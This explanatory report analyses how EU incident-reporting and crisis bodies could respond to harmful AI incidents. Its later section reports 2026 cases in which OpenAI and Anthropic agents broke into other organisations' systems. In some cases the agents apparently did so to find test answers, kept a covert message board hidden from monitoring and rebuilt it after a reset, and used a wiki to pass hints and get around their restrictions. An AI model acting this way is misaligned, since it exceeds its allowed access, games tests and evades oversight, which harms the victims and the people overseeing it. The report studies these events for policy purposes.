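| NIS2 supervisors | Not their main job | Yes, to check compliance | Can order an organisation to warn its customers | With supervisors in other countries | Yes, to essential and important entities |
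| EU-CyCLONe | No | No | Shares information among governments | Yes, for large-scale incidents | No |

CSIRTs do most of the practical work, which includes responding to incidents, analysing evidence and warning other organisations that could be affected next. NIS2 requires member states to staff them so that their services are available at all times. CSIRTs may also exchange information with national response teams outside the EU. The Belgian CSIRT could therefore contact its American counterpart directly, without being bound by the AI Act's rule that limits confidential exchanges abroad to "regulatory authorities".

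ENISA helps these teams and the governments behind them, and mostly gives companies advice. Its paper on frontier AI (ENISA (2026)) offers recommendations, and the Commission's action plan asks it for more guidance from the third quarter of the year. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, has also asked ENISA and the CSIRTs to explain which models are suitable for defensive work and how to isolate them safely. That would help a firm prepare, but a company under attack needs its CSIRT or a private response firm.

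NIS2 supervisors can give orders to the organisation under attack. They can issue an essential entity binding instructions, with deadlines, on the measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident, and can skip the usual hearing if immediate action is necessary. If an essential entity ignores certain orders, the supervisor can have its licence suspended or ask a court to temporarily bar its chief executive from management. National law must set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%.

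The Liège company would probably be an important entity, because parcel delivery is outside the most critical group of sectors. Its supervisor would act only on evidence that the company had broken the rules, and could order it to correct its failings. If the company had done everything right and was attacked through an unknown flaw, the supervisor would have little to order. An electricity distributor of the same size would usually be an essential entity, and its supervisor could order specific steps to contain the attack.

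EU-CyCLONe assesses the effects of a large-scale incident, proposes ways to limit them and supports decisions by political leaders. It can recommend that 27 governments disconnect a vulnerable product, but each government needs its own legal basis to do so.

### The Cybersecurity Reserve and the 2025 blueprint

A CSIRT that is short of staff can ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private response firms under contract. The Cyber Solidarity Act, Regulation (EU) 2025/38, opens the Reserve to national CSIRTs and cyber crisis authorities, EU institutions and some non-EU countries. ENISA runs the Reserve and should answer a request within 48 hours. A victim cannot request this help directly, so the Liège company would need the Belgian authorities to ask for it.

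Member states can also convert unused response services into preparation. The European Commission encourages them to use these for vulnerability scanning, automated penetration tests (trial attacks to find weaknesses) and risk monitoring. For example, a government could have its hospitals scanned before an attack if the AI Office warned it that a stolen model was good at attacking hospital software.

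The Council of the EU adopted the EU's cyber crisis blueprint in June 2025. It describes how EU bodies should work together as an incident grows, with the CSIRTs network handling the technical side, EU-CyCLONe the operational side and the Council the political response. The blueprint is a recommendation, so it is not binding and gives no one new powers over companies. It also applies only once someone recognises a cyber incident, and a provider's report could reach the AI Office well before that. The Commission also uses the name "blueprint" for the access guidance it is preparing with ENISA, which is a separate document.

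### Whether any of them can bind a model provider

ENISA and EU-CyCLONe cannot order a model provider to do anything. A CSIRT can at most require an organisation covered by NIS2 to tell the public about an incident. A NIS2 supervisor can issue binding orders to a model provider if it counts as a cloud company or fits another category in the directive.

Such an order could be very useful after a theft of model weights, since the AI Office apparently cannot use Article 93 to make a provider secure them. A NIS2 supervisor could order a cloud company to repair the weakness in its storage. The order would come from the supervisor in the country where the company has its main establishment or representative, which may not be where the harm occurred. Authorities in other countries can ask that supervisor for help, and it may refuse only on limited grounds.

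It is much less certain that a NIS2 supervisor could order a provider to change how a model behaves or close an attacker's account. The directive mainly concerns the security of an organisation's own systems, but Article 21 also requires organisations to limit the effects of incidents "on other services". A supervisor could argue that this covers a hosted model that is attacking a hospital, though a provider would surely contest that in court.

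Until 11 December 2027, market surveillance authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act can enforce little more than the duty to report. The rest of the law applies from that date and will give them fuller powers over coding agents and other products. One of its security requirements is that products minimise their negative impact on the availability of services on other networks. An agent that knocks a parcel company offline arguably fails that requirement.

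### The single entry point and the new Cybersecurity Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed one online portal for several kinds of incident report. The proposal is part of the broader Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that became law in July 2026. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, ENISA would operate the portal and forward each notification to the national authorities that must receive it, and the NIS2 deadlines would not change.

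The portal would take reports under NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU laws on the resilience of financial firms and critical infrastructure. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reports as "not yet included". *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), from the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE, asks for them to be added. The Council of the EU's note *Guidance for further work* (1 June 2026) lists the AI Act among the laws that the proposal would amend, but the title does not show whether this concerns incident reports.

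Adding AI reports to the portal would not automatically send them to the CSIRTs. If the portal forwarded each report only to the recipients named in the relevant law, a report under Article 55 would still go only to the AI Office and perhaps a market surveillance authority. To change that, legislators would have to add ENISA or the CSIRTs to Article 55 or write a separate forwarding rule.

Some national governments have resisted the portal. In March 2026, six of them, including France and Germany, circulated a joint paper on it (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026). AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council took the whole proposal off its agenda at the end of June, after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The proposal does not appear to have become law since.

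The Commission also proposed a new Cybersecurity Act in January 2026 to replace the law that governs ENISA. It would let ENISA issue early alerts about threats and work with Europol and the CSIRTs to help companies recover from ransomware. In May the Commission was still pressing for quick adoption, according to The Decoder. The Commission's public descriptions of the proposal do not mention a duty to send AI Act reports to ENISA, so ENISA's early alerts about models would still depend on what the AI Office, the providers and the victims chose to tell it.

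## Routes for incidents that are not cyberattacks

If a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, injures people or contributes to a blackout, most of the power to intervene belongs to national police, health authorities and civil protection services, not to CSIRTs. Four EU systems help these services work together across borders. All four predate the AI Act, and their founding laws do not name the AI Office as a source of alerts, but one of them can oblige the Commission to act on what the AI Office knows.

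| System | Who can start it | Can the Commission start it alone? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning and Response System (health) | National health authorities or the Commission | Yes, and it must if the threat meets the criteria | Shared information, a risk assessment, consultation among governments |
| Emergency Response Coordination Centre (civil protection) | The affected country, by asking for help | No | Offers of teams and equipment from other countries |
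| Integrated political crisis response (Council) | The Council presidency | No, but it can agree on the lighter mode with two other bodies | Joint reports, crisis meetings, proposals to the Council |
| Europol (police) | National police, or Europol by asking them to investigate | No, but it can pass on information | Analysis and support for national investigations |

### Health alerts

The Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) keeps the Commission, national health authorities and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) in permanent contact. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* (2022), national authorities or the Commission "shall notify an alert" when a serious cross-border threat to health meets three criteria:

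1. It is unusual or unexpected, could cause significant illness or death, could grow rapidly, or could exceed a country's capacity to respond. Any one of these is enough.
2. It affects or may affect more than one member state.
3. It requires or may require a coordinated EU response.

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, so the Commission has the information in any incident report the Office receives. If a report reveals a threat that meets the criteria and no national authority has issued an alert, the Commission seems to have a duty to issue one. Article 55 of the AI Act contains no comparable duty.

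The duty to share continues after the alert. The Commission must promptly communicate any information it has that may help coordinate the response, such as the type and origin of the agent and how it spreads. It must also make available information that may be relevant to the risk assessment. So even if a hospital in Vienna detects an outbreak first, the AI Office's knowledge of how a model helped cause it should reach the EWRS, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules do not prevent this.

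In practice, someone at the AI Office has to recognise the danger and call the right colleague. The Regulation places the duty on the Commission as a whole. It does not specify when digital officials must contact health officials, and it sets no deadline in hours. Earlier implementing rules, *Alert notifications in the EWRS*, required authorities to send an alert within 24 hours of first becoming aware of a threat, even if details were missing. Those rules were made under the law that the 2022 Regulation replaced, so the limit may no longer be binding, but it is still a sensible target.

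The EWRS covers fewer harms than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers only threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin that spread across borders or carry a significant risk of doing so. A contagious pathogen easily qualifies. A nerve agent meant for one railway station might not, unless the attacker could strike elsewhere or contaminated travellers could carry it abroad. A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves falls outside the EWRS even if people die in several countries, which leaves those deaths to the police and the market surveillance authorities. Unexplained deaths are easier to report, because the "unknown origin" category lets a health authority raise an alert before anyone suspects an AI model.

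After an alert, the Commission can obtain a risk assessment from an EU agency. The ECDC assesses communicable diseases, and the European Chemicals Agency assesses chemical threats within its mandate. Europol must cooperate in the assessment if the threat comes from terrorism or other crime within its mandate. If a threat falls outside every agency's mandate, as a toxin such as ricin may, the Commission provides the assessment itself.

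National health officials then coordinate in the Health Security Committee. A country planning a public health measure must consult the others first, unless the measure is too urgent to wait. The Commission can recommend common measures, but its recommendations are not binding (recital 7). It can also formally recognise a public health emergency at EU level. Recognition lets the EU use its tools for monitoring shortages and buying medicines, and allows the ECDC to send outbreak specialists. It does not give the Commission power to quarantine travellers or close schools.

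### Disasters and damaged infrastructure

The Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) is the Commission's 24-hour crisis centre for civil protection. *Decision No 1313/2013/EU* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2013) defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. This definition is broad enough to cover a blackout or a chemical release in which an AI model played a part.

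Suppose a saboteur uses a model to plan the destruction of substations in Portugal, and parts of Spain also lose power. Portugal must notify Spain without delay, and must also notify the Commission if the effects could be significant. Neither duty applies if another EU law already requires the notification. If Portugal needs generators, it asks for them through the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which forwards the request to the other countries. Each country decides whether it can help, and Portugal directs the teams that arrive. The request lapses after 90 days unless Portugal gives new reasons for continuing it.

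The Commission cannot start this process for Portugal, because the Decision defines "response" as action taken upon a request for assistance. Once Portugal makes a request, the Commission can recommend what other countries should send, and it decides on deployments from rescEU, an EU-funded reserve of equipment. But Article 15(7) rules out "command and control" over national teams. The grid operator is responsible for repairing the substations, and only a Portuguese authority can order a hospital evacuation or electricity rationing.

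The provider's report could still help Portugal. It might show that the saboteur had also asked about substations in France, or describe the method well enough for engineers to protect substations that are still working. When a country requests help, the ERCC must work with that country to gather validated information on the situation, and must send it to all member states. The AI Office could contribute through the ERCC, but the Decision does not require the Office to give the ERCC an incident report.

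The ERCC could also cover for the AI Office at night and at weekends, when an incident report might otherwise go unread. The Commission runs both bodies, so it could have the ERCC take urgent reports about possible disasters without legislators having to change either law.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a law to replace the civil protection Decision. It would create a hub, based on the ERCC, for crises that affect several sectors at once. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency progress report* (2026), governments were concerned that the hub would duplicate existing crisis structures and collect sensitive data. They were still negotiating in June 2026. The presidency wanted the mechanism to cover all natural and human-induced hazards, which would include disasters involving AI, but its report does not mention AI incidents. The hub would be an obvious place for the AI Office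 to send an urgent warning, if the final law or the Commission's own procedures provided for that.

### Political crisis response

The Council's integrated political crisis response arrangements (IPCR) bring governments and EU institutions together when a crisis has wide-ranging impact or political significance. A Council web page, *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, includes acts of terrorism among these crises.

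Under the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018), the country holding the rotating Council presidency decides whether to activate the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements, and any member state can ask it to. If a member state invokes the solidarity clause, the treaty provision on mutual help after a terrorist attack or disaster, the presidency must activate the arrangements in full.

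The Commission cannot do this alone. It can agree with the Council's secretariat and the EU's diplomatic service to start the lighter information-sharing mode, after consulting the presidency. It can also ask the secretariat to open a monitoring page, where governments share reports without activating anything, though the presidency has to agree. An AI Office official with a worrying report would therefore have to persuade senior colleagues to take it to the Council.

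In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the diplomatic service produce joint reports on the crisis. In full activation, participants in meetings led by the presidency also draft response measures for the Council to discuss and decide on. The arrangements give the presidency no power over police, hospitals or AI companies. They help most when governments disagree or need to act together, for example if one country closes its border after an attack and its neighbours object.

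Governments and EU institutions have used the arrangements to practise responding to major crises caused by cyberattacks, natural disasters and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war), as the Council's 2018 decision notes. They could run a similar exercise for an AI-assisted attack.

### Police and Europol

National police can search a home, seize a laboratory and arrest a suspect as soon as national law allows, without waiting for an EU alert.

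Europol, the EU's police agency, cannot do any of these things because its founding law, Regulation (EU) 2016/794, forbids it to apply coercive measures. It analyses information, helps national forces work together, and can ask a country to open an investigation. The country can refuse, but normally has to explain why. Europol deals with terrorism and other serious crime that affects at least two member states or an interest protected by EU policy, so the local police would usually handle a poisoning in one town over a private grudge.

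In April 2025 Henna Virkkunen, whose Commission portfolio also covers security, said that Europol's mandate did not include hybrid threats and sabotage, according to Reuters' *EU Commission to propose expanding the role of pan-European police agency Europol* (2025). If a foreign government used a model to plan an attack on a power cable, Europol might be able to help only if the attack also counted as terrorism or another crime that Europol covers.

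On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law that would expand Europol's mandate, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*. Agence Europe reports that countries could request Europol Support Offices on their territory, staffed by national police experts who would report to both Europol and the local authorities. Under the proposal, Europol would also develop AI tools to analyse data, which is separate from receiving reports about AI incidents. Even under the new law, "executive law enforcement powers remain with the Member States", according to a European Commission (2026) document accompanying the proposal.

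The AI Act does not require a model provider or the AI Office to tell the police anything, but the Digital Services Act might require the provider to. Article 18 of that Act requires a hosting service to inform the police or judicial authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. If the service cannot tell which country is concerned, it informs the authorities where it or its legal representative is based, or Europol, or both. Hosting means storing information at a user's request. A chatbot that keeps its users' conversations arguably does this, though a provider could reply that the chatbot mainly generates text.

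### A biological plot in Rotterdam

At 16:00 on Friday 4 December 2026, an American provider discovers that its model has spent three weeks helping a user in Rotterdam grow and spread a contagious pathogen. The user claims to have a living culture already, but nobody is ill. The provider closes the account and sends a report to the AI Office at 18:00.

The provider may not have had to send that report. None of the harms listed in Article 3(49) has happened yet, so the case looks like a near miss. Waiting for one of them to happen would be foolish, but the AI Act's reporting duty begins too late to help stop a plot like this one.

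| Who could be told | By whom | Does anyone have to tell them? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police and prosecutors | Provider, AI Office or Europol | The provider, if it counts as a hosting service | Search, seize the culture and make an arrest |
| Europol | Provider, AI Office or Dutch police | Not by the provider once it knows the country | Analyse links to other suspects and ask the Dutch to investigate |
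| Dutch health authority | Dutch police, provider or Commission | The Commission, if the alert criteria are met | Raise an EWRS alert and take measures under Dutch law |
| Health authorities elsewhere | Dutch health authority or Commission, through the EWRS | Yes, if the alert criteria are met | Prepare hospitals and take their own national measures |
| ERCC | Dutch government or AI Office | Only the Dutch government, if no other EU notification duty covers the threat | Forward a Dutch request for help |
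| Council presidency (Ireland until 31 December) | Dutch government or Commission | No | Activate the political crisis response |

The provider should call the Dutch police before it reports to the AI Office. The provider has the user's account and payment details and perhaps their address, and only the Dutch authorities can send someone there on Friday night. If the provider hesitated to hand over the conversations, the Dutch authorities could try using the EU's e-evidence law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, which has applied since 18 August 2026. In an emergency that threatens life, it gives a company eight hours to produce the data. As with the Digital Services Act, it is debatable whether the law covers a chatbot.

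It is harder to decide whether to raise a health alert that evening. A contagious pathogen could cross borders, but the only evidence so far is what an anonymous user told a chatbot, and he may be lying. The Regulation allows an alert only if there is a real hazard with a significant risk of spreading, and the AI Office's staff are not well placed to judge that. They could pass the report to the Commission's health officials that evening and let them decide with the Dutch. If the 24-hour limit still applied and the report already revealed a threat that met the criteria, the Commission would have to raise the alert by 18:00 on Saturday.

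The Dutch police might want to keep the matter quiet until they have made an arrest. An EWRS alert is not public, but it goes to authorities in all 27 countries, and a leak could warn the suspect. The Netherlands could rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. That exception protects member states, so the Commission could not use it to justify its own silence. The Commission could still start with a brief alert about the pathogen that left out the suspect's name and address.

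If the police find a living culture, the case for an alert becomes much stronger. If a patient in Rotterdam then falls ill, the alert becomes urgent, and the ECDC would assess the risk together with Europol. Doctors would want to know the strain and whether the suspect had tried to make it resistant to treatment. The conversations might show both, and if the AI Office had that information, the Commission would have to share it through the EWRS.

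## What happened to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems or used their websites without permission. Four of these cases show how the reporting rules work in practice. The companies told the Commission about two of them before telling the public, and outside researchers uncovered the other two. No authority is publicly known to have stopped any of the four.

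| Incident | Who found it | What ended it | When the Commission knew | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | By 21 July | Yes, on an unknown date |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic | Probably the end of the tests | By 30 July | Probably |
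| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki, 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers | Unknown | By 7 September | Disputed |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | Unknown | By 18 September | No, as of 18 September |

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 July, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test left their closed environment and broke into part of the platform's infrastructure, apparently to find the answers to the test. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

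Hugging Face's security team caught and contained the intrusion. On 16 July the company published an account of the attack and said it had told the police (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said in a post quoted by DW that it had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

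The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, which programs use to log in to other programs. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts, but it was still checking whether they had reached its customers' data. If the agents had exposed Europeans' personal data, the company might also have had to tell a data protection authority, but The Record mentions only the police.

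Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later gave it access to models without those filters. A CSIRT that already had such access could have helped sooner.

The two companies' first accounts also disagreed about how the agents had got in. In a case like this, the AI Office gets the provider's account, while the victim's goes to the police or a CSIRT.

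OpenAI had an earlier chance to prevent the breach. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The agents had been exchanging findings on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. The company's monitoring missed the board for about two months, until unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI reset the board and closed the gaps that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The agents kept sharing findings and eventually reached Hugging Face.

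When OpenAI first found the board, the case looked like a near miss, unless the agents had already harmed someone outside the company. A near miss alone does not require a report, so OpenAI probably had no duty to warn the AI Office at the one point when a warning might have prevented the breach.

Senior Commission officials discussed the case with reporters on 31 July, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. The Indian Express quotes them as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI must therefore have briefed the Commission by 21 July. The AI Office could not yet compel the company to answer questions.

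OpenAI also notified the AI Office formally, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the date is not public. OpenAI has signed the Code and knew of its models' involvement by 21 July. If the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, its first report was due by 26 July.

### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 tests, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet. It denied that Claude had escaped from the test environment or tried to.

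Anthropic found the breaches in a later review, so probably nobody stopped the models while they were active, and their access ended when the tests did. Anthropic said it had contacted the three organisations or tried to, so by 30 July it may not have reached all of them. An organisation can't report a breach to a CSIRT until it knows about it, so reporting under the cyber laws may have depended on whether the victims had read Anthropic's message.

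Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell which countries' authorities had an interest in the case.

The Commission knew about the incidents before 30 July, but what Anthropic filed is less clear. On 31 July the officials expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally. On 9 November, journalists in Lisbon asked Henna Virkkunen of the Commission whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported this kind of incident to the AI Office, and she said they had (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Anthropic has therefore probably filed at least one formal report, but nobody has said when, or which of the three breaches it covered.

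### The German-language wiki

From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a dormant German-language wiki for developers to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four security researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to a report by the news agency EFE in ABC Color.

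OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways nobody intended. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The same article notes that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, found the activity. It is unclear why the agents stopped on 2 July.

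*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code lists watching public forums among the methods providers can use to monitor their models. That method could have caught the agents much earlier.

A report from the victim was also unlikely, because a dormant wiki is almost certainly too small to be covered by NIS2, and perhaps nobody was maintaining it. The only formal way for an authority to learn of the incident was through OpenAI.

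News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI used that route. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. EFE and Reuters understood the report to be about the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

Regnier's quoted words fit both versions. He said the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" and had received "an incident report", but did not say the report was about the wiki. The wiki was in the news that week, so it was natural for EFE and Reuters to think he was referring to it. But OpenAI had also reported the Hugging Face breach, and he could have meant that report.

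Euractiv's version seems somewhat more likely. Its article is later and discusses Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems separately. It also mentions the Commission's warning earlier that month that companies should take incident reports seriously, so its reporters had apparently followed the same story. However, it attributes only the statement about RubyGems to a Commission spokesperson. The Commission could settle this by naming the incident the report covers.

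If OpenAI did file a report about the wiki, it may not have needed to. Hennis finds that the incident doesn't clearly involve any of the harms that make an incident serious under the Act. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and chatter on a dormant website is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The attempts to exploit the site's flaws bring the incident closer to being reportable under the Code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attempt on an abandoned site would hardly be serious.

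Regnier declined to say when the report arrived. If the report concerned the wiki and the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had to file it well before telling the public on 5 September, because its leaders had already known for weeks.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which developers download code. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

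A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. The article does not explain what ended the agents' activity.

OpenAI may not have broken the law by not reporting. If its own account is right, it had nothing to report. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, the case was probably a near miss. The duty to report would clearly apply only if the agents had got in and caused harm. OpenAI is best placed to know what happened, since it should have records of what its agents did, and it also decides whether to report. The AI Office can demand those records, but nobody has said publicly whether it has.

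Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI may interpret its reporting duty narrowly, because the one incident it clearly reported also seems to be its most serious. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. The framework may reveal more cases, but it cannot change what the Act requires OpenAI to report.

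### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but experts disagree about whether it had to. If reporting such breaches is voluntary, companies can choose what to include and when to send it, and can stop reporting without risking a fine.

Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, doubts that the duty applied. He cites the exemption in Article 2(8) for testing before release, because OpenAI was internally testing an unreleased model. Article 55 also places its duties on providers of models already on the market. He concludes that the breach "likely falls outside" the reporting rules. OpenAI's account supports his view, because the company said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

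*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues, by contrast, that this breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The best argument for a duty to report is that a released model also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available in Europe. The exemption does not cover tests of a model that is already on sale. A supporting role would be enough, because the Code also counts indirect involvement. GPT-5.6 reached the market too late to qualify for the extra time, until August 2027, that older models have to comply.

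OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model did most of the damage, or that the version of Sol it was testing differed from the one it sold. The exemption might also cover the whole test if GPT-5.6 launched after the weekend of 11 July, when the breach took place. DW dates the launch only to "earlier this month", in July.

The argument also depends on which models OpenAI used. If the company had run the same test with only the unreleased model, Hugging Face would have suffered just as much, but the case for a duty to report would have been far weaker.

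Even if the duty covered the models, the breach also had to be serious to require a report. The agents took data and credentials, which does not clearly amount to serious harm to property under the Act. However, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that OpenAI was required to report.

The duty probably applied to OpenAI, because a released model took part and the company has signed the Code. For an incident involving only unreleased models, Küsters seems to have the better reading of the text.

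Anthropic's case is less clear because one of its models, Mythos 5, was already available to a limited number of partners. If those partners included European companies, Anthropic could hardly argue that the model had not yet reached the EU market. If they were all American, it would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

The wiki and RubyGems cases both raise the question of whether the agents ran on a released model. The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the wiki agents did.

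### The Commission's position and calls to change the law

The Commission has given more than one reason why the Act can apply to these tests. In September it told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October, the official quoted in Punto Informatico instead pointed to the effects of the escape, using Hugging Face as the example. Regnier argued similarly in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

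If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the provider has to assess and secure the model before anything goes wrong, but if the Act applies only because the model has escaped, those duties begin too late to prevent the escape. An unreleased model that breaks into a small American firm with no European customers might be covered under the internal-use argument, but probably not under the argument from effects.

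The argument about escape is also hard to apply to Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic says no model left the test environment, because the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A provider could therefore say that nothing had escaped, although the distinction would matter little to the three organisations.

The Act's exception for testing in real-world conditions does not settle the matter either. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. This definition covers a planned hospital trial, for example, but is a poor fit for an agent that accidentally breaks into somebody else's network.

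Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the existing text cannot leave an escaped agent outside the law.

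Four members of Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have also warned that Europeans are "unprotected" during the research and testing phase. The Commission rejects this, and Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose".

Küsters makes a more modest proposal, that the Commission explain in guidance or in the Code how companies should report serious incidents during tests, or set up a separate channel for these reports. He compares this to aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would be much quicker than a new law, but it could not remove the exemption in Article 2(8).

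The Commission does not appear to have proposed an amendment to Article 2(8).

### What the Commission did with the reports

MLex reported that by 7 September the Commission was working on the incidents with ENISA. This is the clearest public sign that the AI Office discussed them with another authority. It does not show that ENISA saw a provider's report, because the two bodies could have used information the companies had already published.

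Neither MLex nor Euractiv mentions the AI Office sending a report to a CSIRT, a national AI authority, a data protection authority or the police. The Office may still have done so, because an official could have phoned a national authority or shared a report in confidence without either side having to announce it. The police learned of the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face.

The Commission's questions suggest that any forwarding of the incident reports was limited. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents on Friday 6 November, asking how many there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

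More than three months after the companies' first briefings, the Commission still did not have a full list of the incidents in Europe. It could have sent all 27 countries a general warning, but it could not have reliably told each one about the incidents that concerned it.

Virkkunen said the Commission had received reports but lacked a complete picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, but did not identify them.

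In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November, she said that the August requests were general and that the companies had answered them. The detailed questions about the incidents seem to have come only on 6 November. It is unclear whether these questions were formal requests under Article 91.

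The Commission had first relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's cooperation. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The Commission could have sent formal questions about the incidents as early as August.

The incidents may not have been limited to these two companies. In a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico. The agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

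Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always begins with requests for information and could open investigations later, but she did not announce any.
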